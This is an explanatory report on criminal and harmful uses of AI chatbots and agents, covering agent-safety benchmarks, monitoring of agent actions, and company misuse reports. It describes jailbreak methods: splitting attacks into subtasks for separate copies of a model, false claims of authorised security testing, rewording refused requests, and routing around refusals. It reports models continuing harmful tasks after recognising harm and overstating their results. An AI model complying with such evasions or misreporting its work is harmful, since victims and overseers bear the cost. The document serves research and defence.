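Companies would worry less about new functions if a model acting as an agent refused everything it refuses in conversation. In 2024, researchers began systematically testing whether models do this.

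AgentHarm used harmless imitations of real tools, such as a search engine and an email program, and scored how much of each task the agent completed. Without any jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 refused 1% of the tasks, GPT-4o 49% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85%. Andriushchenko and colleagues also wrote similar requests that needed only a written answer. When asked directly, every model they compared refused these more often than the tool tasks. For the Claude models, the difference was seven percentage points. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 44 requests. If that was the sample size, the difference was three requests and could be chance.

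Some companies offer a setting that pushes the model to call a tool. In testing, this setting cut Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rate from 84% to 63%, probably because a tool call replaces the opening words in which a model would normally refuse.

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that operate a web browser. Its test, BrowserART, contains 100 harmful tasks, run mostly on 40 imitation websites. In 47 tasks, the agent writes something harmful and sends or posts it. In the other 53, the harm is in what the agent does on a site, such as trying one password after another. The researchers tested agents built on eight models from 2024 and counted attempts at the tasks, whether or not they succeeded.

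GPT-4o attempted 12% of the requests in conversation and 74% as a browser agent. Some agents wrote "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then continued clicking. Telling a model that it had tools made little difference, and neither did putting a long web page before the request, except with Gemini 1.5. Kumar and colleagues suspect that safety training included too few examples of agents at work, which would be a case of mismatched generalisation.

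Jailbreaks written for conversation led agents to attempt more of the tasks. Across five approaches, including the plain request, the GPT-4o agent attempted every task at least once, and the Claude 3 Opus agent attempted 41%.

Later studies found the same gap with newer models. Tian and colleagues found it by giving models 52 common harmful requests in identical words, once in conversation and once as agents operating a computer. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a web agent that failed to refuse nearly half of the malicious tasks that its underlying model always refused. The survey also reports that building a model into a coding agent made attacks succeed 1.6 times as often on average.

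| Study | Model | What the researchers counted | In conversation | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | GPT-4o | Requests not refused | 27% | 50% |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Requests not refused | 5% | 11% |
| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4o | Requests attempted | 12% | 74% |
| Tian and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | Requests completed | 4% | 21% |
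| Tian and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Requests completed | 10% | 44% |

The studies counted different things, so the sizes of their gaps can't be compared. Part of the gap may also come from how researchers set up their agents. Tian and colleagues told their agent to try its best, not to give up easily, and to return only commands, short codes and a brief reflection. Like the multiple-choice format that made small models refuse less, these instructions leave little room for a refusal. But many real agents run under similar instructions, because their users want them to finish the job.

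In 2026 Sun and colleagues moved the test to a physical phone with commercial apps. They drew harmful tasks from six laws and regulations and 34 official sources on violations, and ran 50 of them from start to finish without a jailbreak. A person approved every step and normally stopped the last harmful step, such as the tap that would publish an abusive comment.

| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks refused | Average time per task |
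|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone | 96% | 0% | 89 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 14% | 320 s |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 78% | 20% | 272 s |
| GUI-Owl 1.5 8B | 78% | 0% | 58 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 76% | 204 s |

The researchers needed 78 seconds per task by hand, so the small GUI-Owl model, which anyone can download, was faster than a person.

These refusal rates make some models look worse than they are. The list of violations includes posts that show off wealth or argue against marriage. Such posts are lawful in many countries, and a model trained in one of them has no obvious reason to refuse. But the models were also poor at refusing fraud. When Sun and colleagues tested only the first step of each task in a larger set, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2% of the tasks involving harassment and 1.4% of those involving fraud. Fraud is harder to recognize than harassment because a swindler's message can look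 like an ordinary one.

GPT-5.4's result suggests that refusals can carry over from chat to an agent's actions. GPT-4o had been the worst of the eight models in BrowserART when asked directly. The tests are too different to measure OpenAI's progress, but GPT-5.4's 76% would be hard to explain if agents were unable to refuse.

Other models could detect harm but didn't refuse harmful tasks. When Sun and colleagues asked GUI-Owl whether instructions were harmful, it identified 69% of the harmful ones, but it refused none when given such instructions as tasks. Parts of the model's internal activity associated with safety were much weaker when the instruction came as a task. Strengthening them restored some refusals, so safety training for agents may be able to build on what the model already has.

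An agent also has many chances to refuse during a long task. GPT-5.4 refused 38% of tasks in the larger set at the first step, but it refused 76% of the 50 tasks on the phone at some point. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports less encouraging results from tests in which the user's instruction looks harmless and the harm appears only while the agent is working. Safety training worked mainly in the first few steps. Agents built on Claude 4.5 models still carried out harmful actions in nearly half of the tasks, and open-source agents did so in more than 90%. The instructions represent users who mean no harm, but a criminal could word a request just as innocently.

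### Judging actions with filters built for text

A text filter can look for forbidden information, but an agent's actions often contain none. Tian and colleagues give the example of copying all the pictures in one folder to another, which could be a backup or the first stage of a theft. A monitoring model classified the commands as harmless when given only those, but flagged the task when also given the user's instruction and the agent's reasoning.

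Across all the agents, such monitors caught an average of 77% of the harmful tasks and did worse on computer tasks than on ordinary harmful requests. Having the monitor first summarise each step and then judge the summaries together improved the results by up to 13%. These rates cover only harmful tasks, so they don't show how often the monitors would flag harmless ones.

Some actions are harmful only when repeated. Reporting one post to a website's moderators can help them, but reporting every post by a rival can drive him off the site. A filter that scores each report separately gives the hundredth the same score as the first. For ten of the tasks in BrowserART, Kumar and colleagues used simple rules instead, such as counting password attempts and classifying more than three as harmful. Such rules work well if the company knows in advance what to count and how much is normal.

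Whether an action is harmful can also depend on where it happens. Sun and colleagues give the example of a comment saying that no face is visible, which is helpful under a blank video but insulting under a live broadcast of a real person. A filter would have to examine the screen as well as the words.

Checking every step also multiplies false positives. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless steps, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it interrupts a harmless task of 30 steps, the most that Sun and colleagues allowed their agents, is

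`1 − (1 − 0.005)^30 ≈ 0.14`

or about one task in seven.

Output filters can also act too late when the chatbot is an agent. A filter can hold back a harmful answer before the user reads it, but by then the agent may already have sent the email or made the payment. Mia and colleagues, in their September 2026 review of jailbreaks on agents, tested an attack that splits a harmful goal into a series of subtasks. The attack raised the share of unsafe plans from 26% to 91%, while the share of harmful final answers fell slightly, from 13.5% to 11.5%. When the researchers added a defence in which the model evaluates its own answer, harmful final answers dropped to zero, but 94% of the plans and most of the task-related tool calls were still unsafe.

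An unsafe plan causes harm only if it is carried out, and the small open-weight models in this experiment might have failed to carry out many of the plans. The result still shows that an attack success rate can be misleading when researchers judge only the final answer. The self-check also raised the response time from 122 to 503 seconds.

To prevent harm, a filter has to check each action before the agent takes it, and the agent has to wait each time. In tests by Xin and colleagues, o3 took seven seconds per exchange. At that rate, checking a ten-step task would take more than a minute.

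## Illegal uses on record, function by function

Most of what the public knows about crimes committed with chatbots comes from the companies that run the chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic ban accounts that break their rules and publish reports on some of them. They can read the conversations, so they have good evidence of what someone asked for and what the model answered. They know much less about who the person was, whether the plan worked and what the victims lost. They can also ban someone without proving anything in court, so most of these cases are allegations, even when the evidence looks strong.

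The published cases aren't a representative sample either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes the most notable and novel cases the company found. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, pointed out that Anthropic gave no broader figures on how much misuse it detects. The cases can therefore show what people have done with each function, but not how often.

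### Text

Much fraud consists of writing to people, which chatbots could do from the start. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write social media advertisements for a dating service, Klub Romantis. The advertisements led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram. There, workers using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for a series of "missions", ending with the largest payment, which the workers called the "kill".

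People still ran this scam, but they used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers and to write daily reports on how much each victim might still pay. One user who asked for tax advice gave his occupation as "scammer". OpenAI thinks the group probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scammers' own messages suggest they made thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI could not verify. OpenAI mentions no jailbreak, and the group hardly needed one, because a flirtatious message or a translation looks much the same whether or not the sender is honest.

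Another group targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. It used ChatGPT to invent at least six law firms that promised to recover the losses, then charged the victims fees in advance. It most often asked for translation, including replies in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm published warnings about the scam, which gives the allegation some outside support.

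OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Cambodian scam network that used AI to make its existing work faster and less error-prone. The same report covers a group of Chinese-language accounts whose users wanted help with phishing, which is sending messages that trick people into giving away passwords or installing malware.

Influence operations are harder to classify as crimes, because secretly running fake accounts for a government breaks the companies' rules, but whether it breaks the law depends on the country. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, and OpenAI learned from this that the campaign had apparently gone ahead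 without its model. Investigators found posts online with matching hashtags and cartoons, but those posts drew almost no reaction.

Another of OpenAI's cases is close to an experiment on whether AI writing makes propaganda more effective. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 on an account with 827. Since the tweets came from the same prompt, audience size probably mattered far more than who or what wrote them.

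Anthropic's cases fit this explanation. A network that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles drew little visible response. A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic reached a real audience because it already had a radio station to broadcast what Claude wrote. Investigators from a project that tracks the Wagner mercenary group had tipped Anthropic off to it.

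### Images

Image editing let users turn strangers' photographs into sexual pictures, which text generation could not do. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X did this on a large scale with Grok, the chatbot built into it. Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026) describes people making such pictures of women and children with simple text prompts. The problem was mostly a missing safeguard, so few users would have needed a jailbreak. Grok could also share its pictures publicly on X, and editing combined with sharing does more damage than either function alone.

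Computer Weekly reported figures from the research group AI Forensics, whose study drew on 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. People in "minimal attire" appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those images showed people who appeared to be women. The figures show what users mostly wanted from the tool, but they don't measure how many offences were committed, because a bikini picture of a consenting adult would fall into the same category as one that a stranger made to humiliate the woman shown.

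On 12 January, Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into whether X had failed in its legal duty to protect people from illegal content. Malaysia restricted access to Grok the same day. X then announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* notes that these limits applied only where such pictures are illegal. They applied to all users in those places, so X had restricted the function itself instead of trying to identify who would misuse it.

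Ofcom welcomed the change on 15 January but continued its investigation, which could lead to a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* reports that the UK's data protection regulator also opened an investigation. The sexual pictures were public and had harmed the people in them, but at that stage neither regulator had found that X broke the law. Ofcom's next step was to issue a provisional decision.

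In June 2026, the British security company Mindgard reported that it could get sexual and graphically violent pictures from the public version of ChatGPT. This was a research demonstration, with no offender and no known victim. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026), which summarises the BBC's report, says that small, innocent-looking instructions got past the safeguards. The researchers also warned that people could use the model to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. OpenAI replied that it had added safeguards against this type of prompt.

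Mindgard's researchers evaded protections that OpenAI had in place, and a better filter might have stopped them. X, however, had left Grok open to ordinary requests, so it had to decide to block them before a better filter could help.

Pictures are useful in ordinary fraud too. The scammers behind the fake law firms used OpenAI's models to make a forged membership card for the New York State Bar Association.

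### Voice and live video

Cloned voices have led to at least one clear ruling by a regulator. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got phone calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraging them from voting. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted he was behind the calls. The US Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for the calls, which also displayed a false caller number. In 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

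Cloned voices have also helped steal money. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with what looked and sounded like senior colleagues, a loss Arup later confirmed. In both cases the offenders used software for imitating people and didn't have to get past a chatbot's refusal. But the cases show how a convincing voice helps a fraud, which a company has to consider before it gives a chatbot a voice.

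A dating fraud from 2026 shows what offenders do when a chatbot lacks this function. According to Anthropic, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in chats with at least 25,000 real users. It handled about 2.36 million messages, and users paid to keep chatting.

Claude couldn't make live video calls or follow a user back on social media, so the studio hired people who could, about one for every three invented personas. Their main job was to reassure users who had begun to doubt that their matches were real. Another company's model suggested replies for the workers to send, and a third model made pictures. Giving Claude a convincing face and voice might have removed one of the studio's main reasons for employing people.

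Claude rarely objected. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing companion, and nothing in a single conversation revealed how the apps made money. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic examined, Claude recognised in its private reasoning that someone was being harmed, including when users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, but it stayed in character. In laboratory tests, models have also recognised harm and still taken part, but here the users were paying customers.

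### Code and agents

Some offenders used chatbots to get hired by companies before others used them to break into companies. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean workers who took remote programming jobs under false identities to earn money for their government's weapons programmes. They appeared unable to do basic technical tasks or communicate professionally without Claude. Claude had no reason to refuse the programming work, which was legitimate even though the workers had obtained the jobs by fraud.

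Agents have carried out parts of attacks as well as supplying code. In the same report, Anthropic describes one criminal who used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data and extort money from at least 17 organisations in about a month. The targets included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code searched for vulnerable systems, helped to break into networks, copied files and examined the victims' finances to decide how much to demand. It also wrote the ransom notes threatening to publish the data, with demands ranging from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

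The criminal got past Claude's refusals partly by claiming, in a file of standing instructions, that he was testing companies' security under official contracts. Many of Anthropic's customers could truthfully claim the same. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this kind of activity. Its account of the case includes the criminal's demands but not how much the victims paid.

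Google reported a similar trick in November 2025. Its chatbot Gemini refused to help a hacker linked to China, then answered after the hacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a larger operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Its operators falsely claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defences. Their software used decomposition, dividing each attack into small technical tasks for separate copies of Claude that could not see the whole plan. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

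Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours searching a database and extracting data, while the human work took five to 20 minutes. People still chose the targets, approved the move from looking for flaws to exploiting them, and decided what to steal.

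The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work or supposedly secret information that was already public. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Most hackers on record have used AI more modestly. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 574 used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, and only 54 used it to move between systems inside a network they had already entered. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the figures may not describe all misuse. The study also found that 80% of these users worked with Claude Code, but that those who used only the ordinary chatbot posed about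 as much risk.

Anthropic's 2026 cases include operations in which agents did a great deal of the work inside victims' systems:

| Who was responsible, according to Anthropic | What the agents did | What people still did | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies linked to Russia | Ran phishing campaigns and rebuilt malware whenever security software detected it | Chose targets, directed intrusions and refined the agents' instructions | More than 20 organisations targeted, and over 300,000 identity records stolen from a North African authority |
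| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Explored victims' systems, wrote programs and extracted data | Set general goals and demanded money | More than a terabyte stolen from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
| One French-speaking political activist | Looked for weaknesses, reviewed code and checked each other's findings | Picked the political targets and published the data | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets, and about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |

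Independent reports support parts of the Russian case. Microsoft had reported in July on the same method of attacking hotel guests through compromised Wi-Fi services, and other public reports linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In the activist's case, one person used Claude to build a search engine for stolen personal data, filled it with tens of millions of entries and published it on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

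The activist also ran the whole campaign on other people's access to Claude, using keys that customers had accidentally exposed online and mixing the attack traffic with the customers' own. ShinyHunters affiliates used keys stolen during their break-ins, including one that worked for about three weeks. The victims paid for the computing, and the accounts were in their names. A company that bans the account used in an attack may therefore ban an innocent customer, while the offender switches to another key.

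According to Anthropic, the attackers in the hacking operations it describes used stolen passwords, phishing and known weaknesses, and none of the operations depended on a completely new technique. But one person could attack many more victims at once. In one breach, ShinyHunters went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, agents did nearly all the work of copying login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

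More autonomy did not always mean more harm. In several of the worst break-ins Anthropic describes, a person directed every step. People also kept the decisions they cared about most, such as whom to attack and how to profit. All the hacking cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious hacking with its more capable and more heavily guarded Fable and Mythos models. This could mean that the safeguards worked, that offenders had little chance to use the models, or that some misuse went unnoticed.

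### Scientific research

Anthropic's biology cases differ from the hacking cases because the research may have been lawful where the scientists did it. In May 2026, the company found a researcher outside the United States using Claude for work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such research could give early warning of a pandemic, but it could also help someone cause one. The researcher had disguised the account's location and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.

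Filters on Anthropic's stronger models would have blocked the riskiest parts of this work, so all the exchanges took place on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two weaker models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic judged that Claude had provided mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. The filters didn't stop the project, but they appear to have reduced what the researcher gained.

In two other cases, Claude helped researchers study toxins that could lead to new medicines or to poisons. The filters let most of this through because Anthropic had built them to keep beginners away from known weapons, not to judge a specialist's plans for a new compound. Anthropic wants to check who its users are before giving them the most powerful biology functions, which fits the argument that a filter can't tell a defender from a criminal when both send the same words.

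Another group built a service that gave customers access to several models and routed requests to more permissive models when Claude would reject them. Its developers tested the service with forbidden requests, and a test failed if the request reached Claude. Claude had written much of the code, which the developers had described as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

### Surveillance

Surveillance of critics and minorities combines several functions: collecting posts in many languages, translating them, identifying who wrote them and summarising the results for officials. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes people linked to governments in Mali, China and Iran using Claude for this. In Mali, a single consultant built a system that compiled dossiers on people using data from the country's mobile operators. In China, one office with an AI assistant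 had replaced several teams of analysts in monitoring religious groups, and it produced thousands of investigations a month.

These users broke Anthropic's rules, but the states they worked for are unlikely to treat them as criminals. Their uses count as illegal only under other countries' laws or international human rights law. The potential harm is serious either way. One group collected details of Uyghurs in Syria who had money troubles or family in Xinjiang, and used Claude to write to people who might inform on Uyghur fighters.

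Claude sometimes refused part of a job and did the rest:

| Operation | What Claude refused | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Search for informants on Uyghurs in Syria | To help with covert interrogation and create fake personas in bulk | It still translated replies and advised on the recruitment messages |
| Chinese police work on people likely to protest or petition | To write a weekly report on suppressing unrest | After another prompt, it gave guidance on controlling ten named citizens |
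| Russian-run radio station in the Central African Republic | To name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them | The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead |

In a case linked to the Chinese police work, Claude complied over many sessions without objecting. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards worked inconsistently. The refusals may still have protected some people, such as those the radio station wanted to name as militants. But an operator who is refused help with one step of a long task can often reword the request or do that step himself. The planners of the campaign against Takaichi apparently carried out every step themselves.

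OpenAI had found similar uses earlier. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes accounts, apparently from China, that used OpenAI's models in connection with a surveillance operation OpenAI called "Peer Review". The users had ChatGPT correct code and write sales material for a tool that monitored social media for protests. They also used a model from another American company.

Hussain and Vincent cite this case as a reason for their own study, published in October 2026, which tested whether ChatGPT would help with surveillance. They prepared 110 requests, some from drafts that Claude had written, and judged the answers without spying on anyone or building the systems ChatGPT described. The test can therefore show that ChatGPT would give such help to an ordinary user who hadn't logged in, but it can't show that the help would work or that anyone has used it.

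ChatGPT was most willing to help with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, such as designs for a social credit system, and gave substantial guidance on 11 of 12. Physical infrastructure, such as networks of cameras and sensors, came next with 12 of 15. It was least willing to help with disinformation and censorship, giving substantial guidance on 8 of 18 requests. The gap between infrastructure and disinformation is plausible because cities and shops buy cameras for lawful reasons, while few people have a legitimate reason to spread false news. The categories are small, however.

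The researchers also resent the 22 plain requests that had failed, this time adding a short passage adapted from an earlier jailbreak study. Eight more succeeded, bringing the total to 41 of 55, though some of them might have succeeded on a second try without the passage. Of the 40 successful answers to the requests written as jailbreaks, 35 mentioned no law, policy or ethical concern and suggested no less intrusive alternative, so a user who didn't already know that the request was a problem would not have learned it from them.

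## Whether illegal use has grown with functionality

Reports of crimes committed with chatbots have become more common as companies have added functions. But chatbots have also gained users, companies have got better at detecting misuse, and victims have learned to recognise and report it. Each of these changes would raise the number of known cases even if the new functions had made nobody more likely to commit a crime.

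The number of cases a company records in a year is roughly

`R = N × m × d`

where *N* is the number of users, *m* is the share who use the chatbot illegally, and *d* is the share of those whom the company detects. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, one in 10,000 misuses it, and the company detects 5% of the misusers. It records 50 cases. The next year the company adds a payment tool, the number of users doubles, and a new classifier raises detection to 10%. The company now records 200 cases, although the share of users who break the law hasn't changed.

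If new functions cause illegal use, they should raise *m* or the harm from each case. They may also raise *N*, because people choose a chatbot partly for what it can do, and some of the new users will be criminals.

The effects of a model's skill and its functions are hard to separate because companies often release a new tool together with a better model. If fraud then increases, the tool may be responsible, or the model may have become better at writing to victims. Removing the tool would help only if the tool was responsible.

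### Cases without a denominator

The rate of misuse is the number of cases divided by the number of users, but company reports include only some of the cases. For example, dividing the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study of banned hackers by the number of Claude users would give a rate that depended mostly on which accounts Anthropic noticed and could classify. The number of bans can also rise because a company has tightened its rules.

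Case reports also exaggerate the role of new functions when companies choose the most novel cases, as Anthropic did in 2026. Read in chronological order, such reports will seem to show agents replacing chat, even if most offenders still use chatbots to write letters. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming a core tool in cybercrime, Anthropic warns* treats the cases in one Anthropic report as part of a broader shift across advanced AI systems, which may be right but can't be established from selected cases.

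Incident databases, which collect public reports of harm, cover more than one company, but they miss crimes that nobody noticed or wrote about. Their totals also rise when journalists take more interest in AI. AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* adds that reports don't always include which model the offender used or how well the defences worked. Without the model's name, a researcher can't tell which functions the offender had.

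The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of published research, reached a similar conclusion. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, it documented growing misuse of AI-generated text, audio and images but found little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. Because the report is a review, its precision is limited by that of the studies it draws on.

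### What the police count

Police figures come from victims' reports, so they don't depend on what a chatbot company detects. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total).

The FBI had not recorded AI-related losses in earlier years, so these figures can't show whether such losses have grown. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion from 2024 to 2025. Even if AI-related losses had been zero in 2024, the $893 million recorded in 2025 would account for only about a fifth of that increase.

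The true share could be larger, because many victims can't tell that a message or voice came from a machine. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The FBI argues that investment fraud shows how much AI use victims miss, since AI-related complaints account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses. But that gap would also exist if most investment fraud didn't involve AI. The count could also be too high, because some victims may wrongly suspect AI, and "AI-related information" might include a swindler's promise of a nonexistent AI trading program.

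Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) relies mainly on reporting from police forces and describes trends without estimating AI's share of them. It calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime and says generative AI has helped criminals personalise their approaches and reach more people. Voice chatbots now screen potential victims before a human scammer takes over.

Europol also describes other causes of growth. Criminals buy advertisements on large platforms, open accounts at online banks with quick sign-up, and use SIM boxes, devices that hold hundreds of phone cards. One network of seven Latvians ran 1,200 of these devices with 40,000 cards, and its customers used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts. Fraud of this kind could have expanded greatly without chatbots. Europol describes agents as still "a developing driver" of crime, although it says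 in its outlook that some criminals have begun to automate entire operations with them.

TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* cites Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, in which a partner's data showed that AI-generated text in malicious emails had doubled over two years. This is good evidence that criminals are adopting AI, to the extent that software can recognise AI-written text. It doesn't show that they are sending more emails or deceiving more people.

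### Before and after a new function

A stronger test would compare illegal use shortly before and after a company releases a single function. The number of users, the law and police practices change little in a few weeks, so a sudden jump would be hard to explain without the new function.

The release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 allows a crude version of this test, because it gave the public a free and fluent writer of letters. The FBI's totals for all internet crime run from well before that date:

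| Year | Reported losses | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

Losses grew faster in percentage terms before ChatGPT than after it, but the largest dollar increases came in 2024 and 2025. Neither pattern is strong evidence about the effect of chatbots, because the totals cover every kind of internet crime, and an effect of a few per cent would not be visible among the other changes. The table does show that internet fraud was already growing very quickly when chatbots arrived, so they did not start the rise.

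Grok's image editing comes closer to a natural experiment. X's users began making sexual pictures of strangers on a large scale in late December 2025, and X restricted the function in mid-January. To measure its effect, a researcher would count such pictures on X before and after the release, and do the same on sites that had gained no new function:

`effect = (after − before, on X) − (after − before, elsewhere)`

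If, hypothetically, the weekly count rose from 100 to 900 on X and from 100 to 300 elsewhere, subtracting the second increase from the first would suggest that the function added about 600 pictures a week. This subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced all the sites, such as news coverage that gave people the idea. It would overstate the function's effect if people switched from other sites to Grok, because each picture that moved would raise the count on X and lower the count elsewhere without adding to the total.

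The AI Forensics figures cover one week in which people were already using Grok this way, so they include no earlier period for comparison. They still support a limited causal claim, because users couldn't have made these pictures with a chatbot that only wrote text. Nobody knows how many of those users would have used another image editor if Grok hadn't offered one.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 made a very capable model unavailable for more than two weeks, but it could not show whether illegal use falls when capability is removed. Anthropic had found no malicious hacking with that model, and its other models remained available, so there was no known misuse whose decline anyone could have measured.

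### The same requests with and without a function

Researchers can also vary only the model, sending the same requests to each one. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, run at AISI with 14 models and three crimes: romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a company's chief executive. Police and policy experts checked the scenarios. Each conversation had 12 fixed prompts, two for each of six stages, from planning the crime to reaching more victims. A grading model scored each of the 20,088 answers twice on a scale from 1 (a refusal) to 6, for how ready it was to use and for how far it went beyond an ordinary web search.

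The models gave little practical help. On readiness for use, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or more, meaning a criminal could use the material immediately. For the two open-weight models that other developers had altered to remove refusals, 22.5% of answers scored 4 or more.

A version of OpenAI's o4-mini that could search the web was slightly less helpful than the ordinary one, scoring 1.94 against 2.08 for readiness when the requests sounded harmless. OpenAI may have given the search version stronger safeguards, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of search, so the lower score doesn't rule out that added functions increase misuse. Among models that reason before answering, longer reasoning was associated with more help. But newer and larger models weren't consistently more helpful than older and smaller ones, and the choice of model mattered more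 than the type of fraud or the criminal's supposed expertise. Safeguards probably explain much of the variation between models.

Mai and colleagues tested only text, and the models had no tools except search. They used simple jailbreaks and had experts judge what a web search would find instead of having a group of people search. Their results therefore concern the quality of advice, not whether a model that can make calls or payments leads to more fraud. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk*, argue more generally that tests of a model's abilities need to be combined with analysis of how attackers operate and what damage they do. A model may save a criminal enough time to make an otherwise unprofitable fraud profitable, even if it adds nothing to the criminal's knowledge.

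### What offenders could use instead

Even when a chatbot function is clearly linked to a crime, the crime might have happened without that function. If an offender can get the same help elsewhere, removing the function from one chatbot only leads them to use a different tool.

In hacking, the main alternative is an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that leading open models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks, including one that requires a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks and a nearly seven-month-old one on that network.

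The estimate is based on two open models. The second, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse on the network than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was not among the best at hacking even then. AISI also warned that the result doesn't predict when open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, another leading open model, performed well below the newest closed ones. Open models may therefore take longer than seven months to match the most advanced abilities of closed models.

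Open models have few other drawbacks for a criminal. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. One long attempt on the network cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. Offenders can also add tools to open models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the dominant open standard for connecting agents to other software. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* compares MCP to a universal plug because a tool built for it works with any compatible agent. Even if a company withholds a payment tool from its own chatbot, someone can still connect one to an open model.

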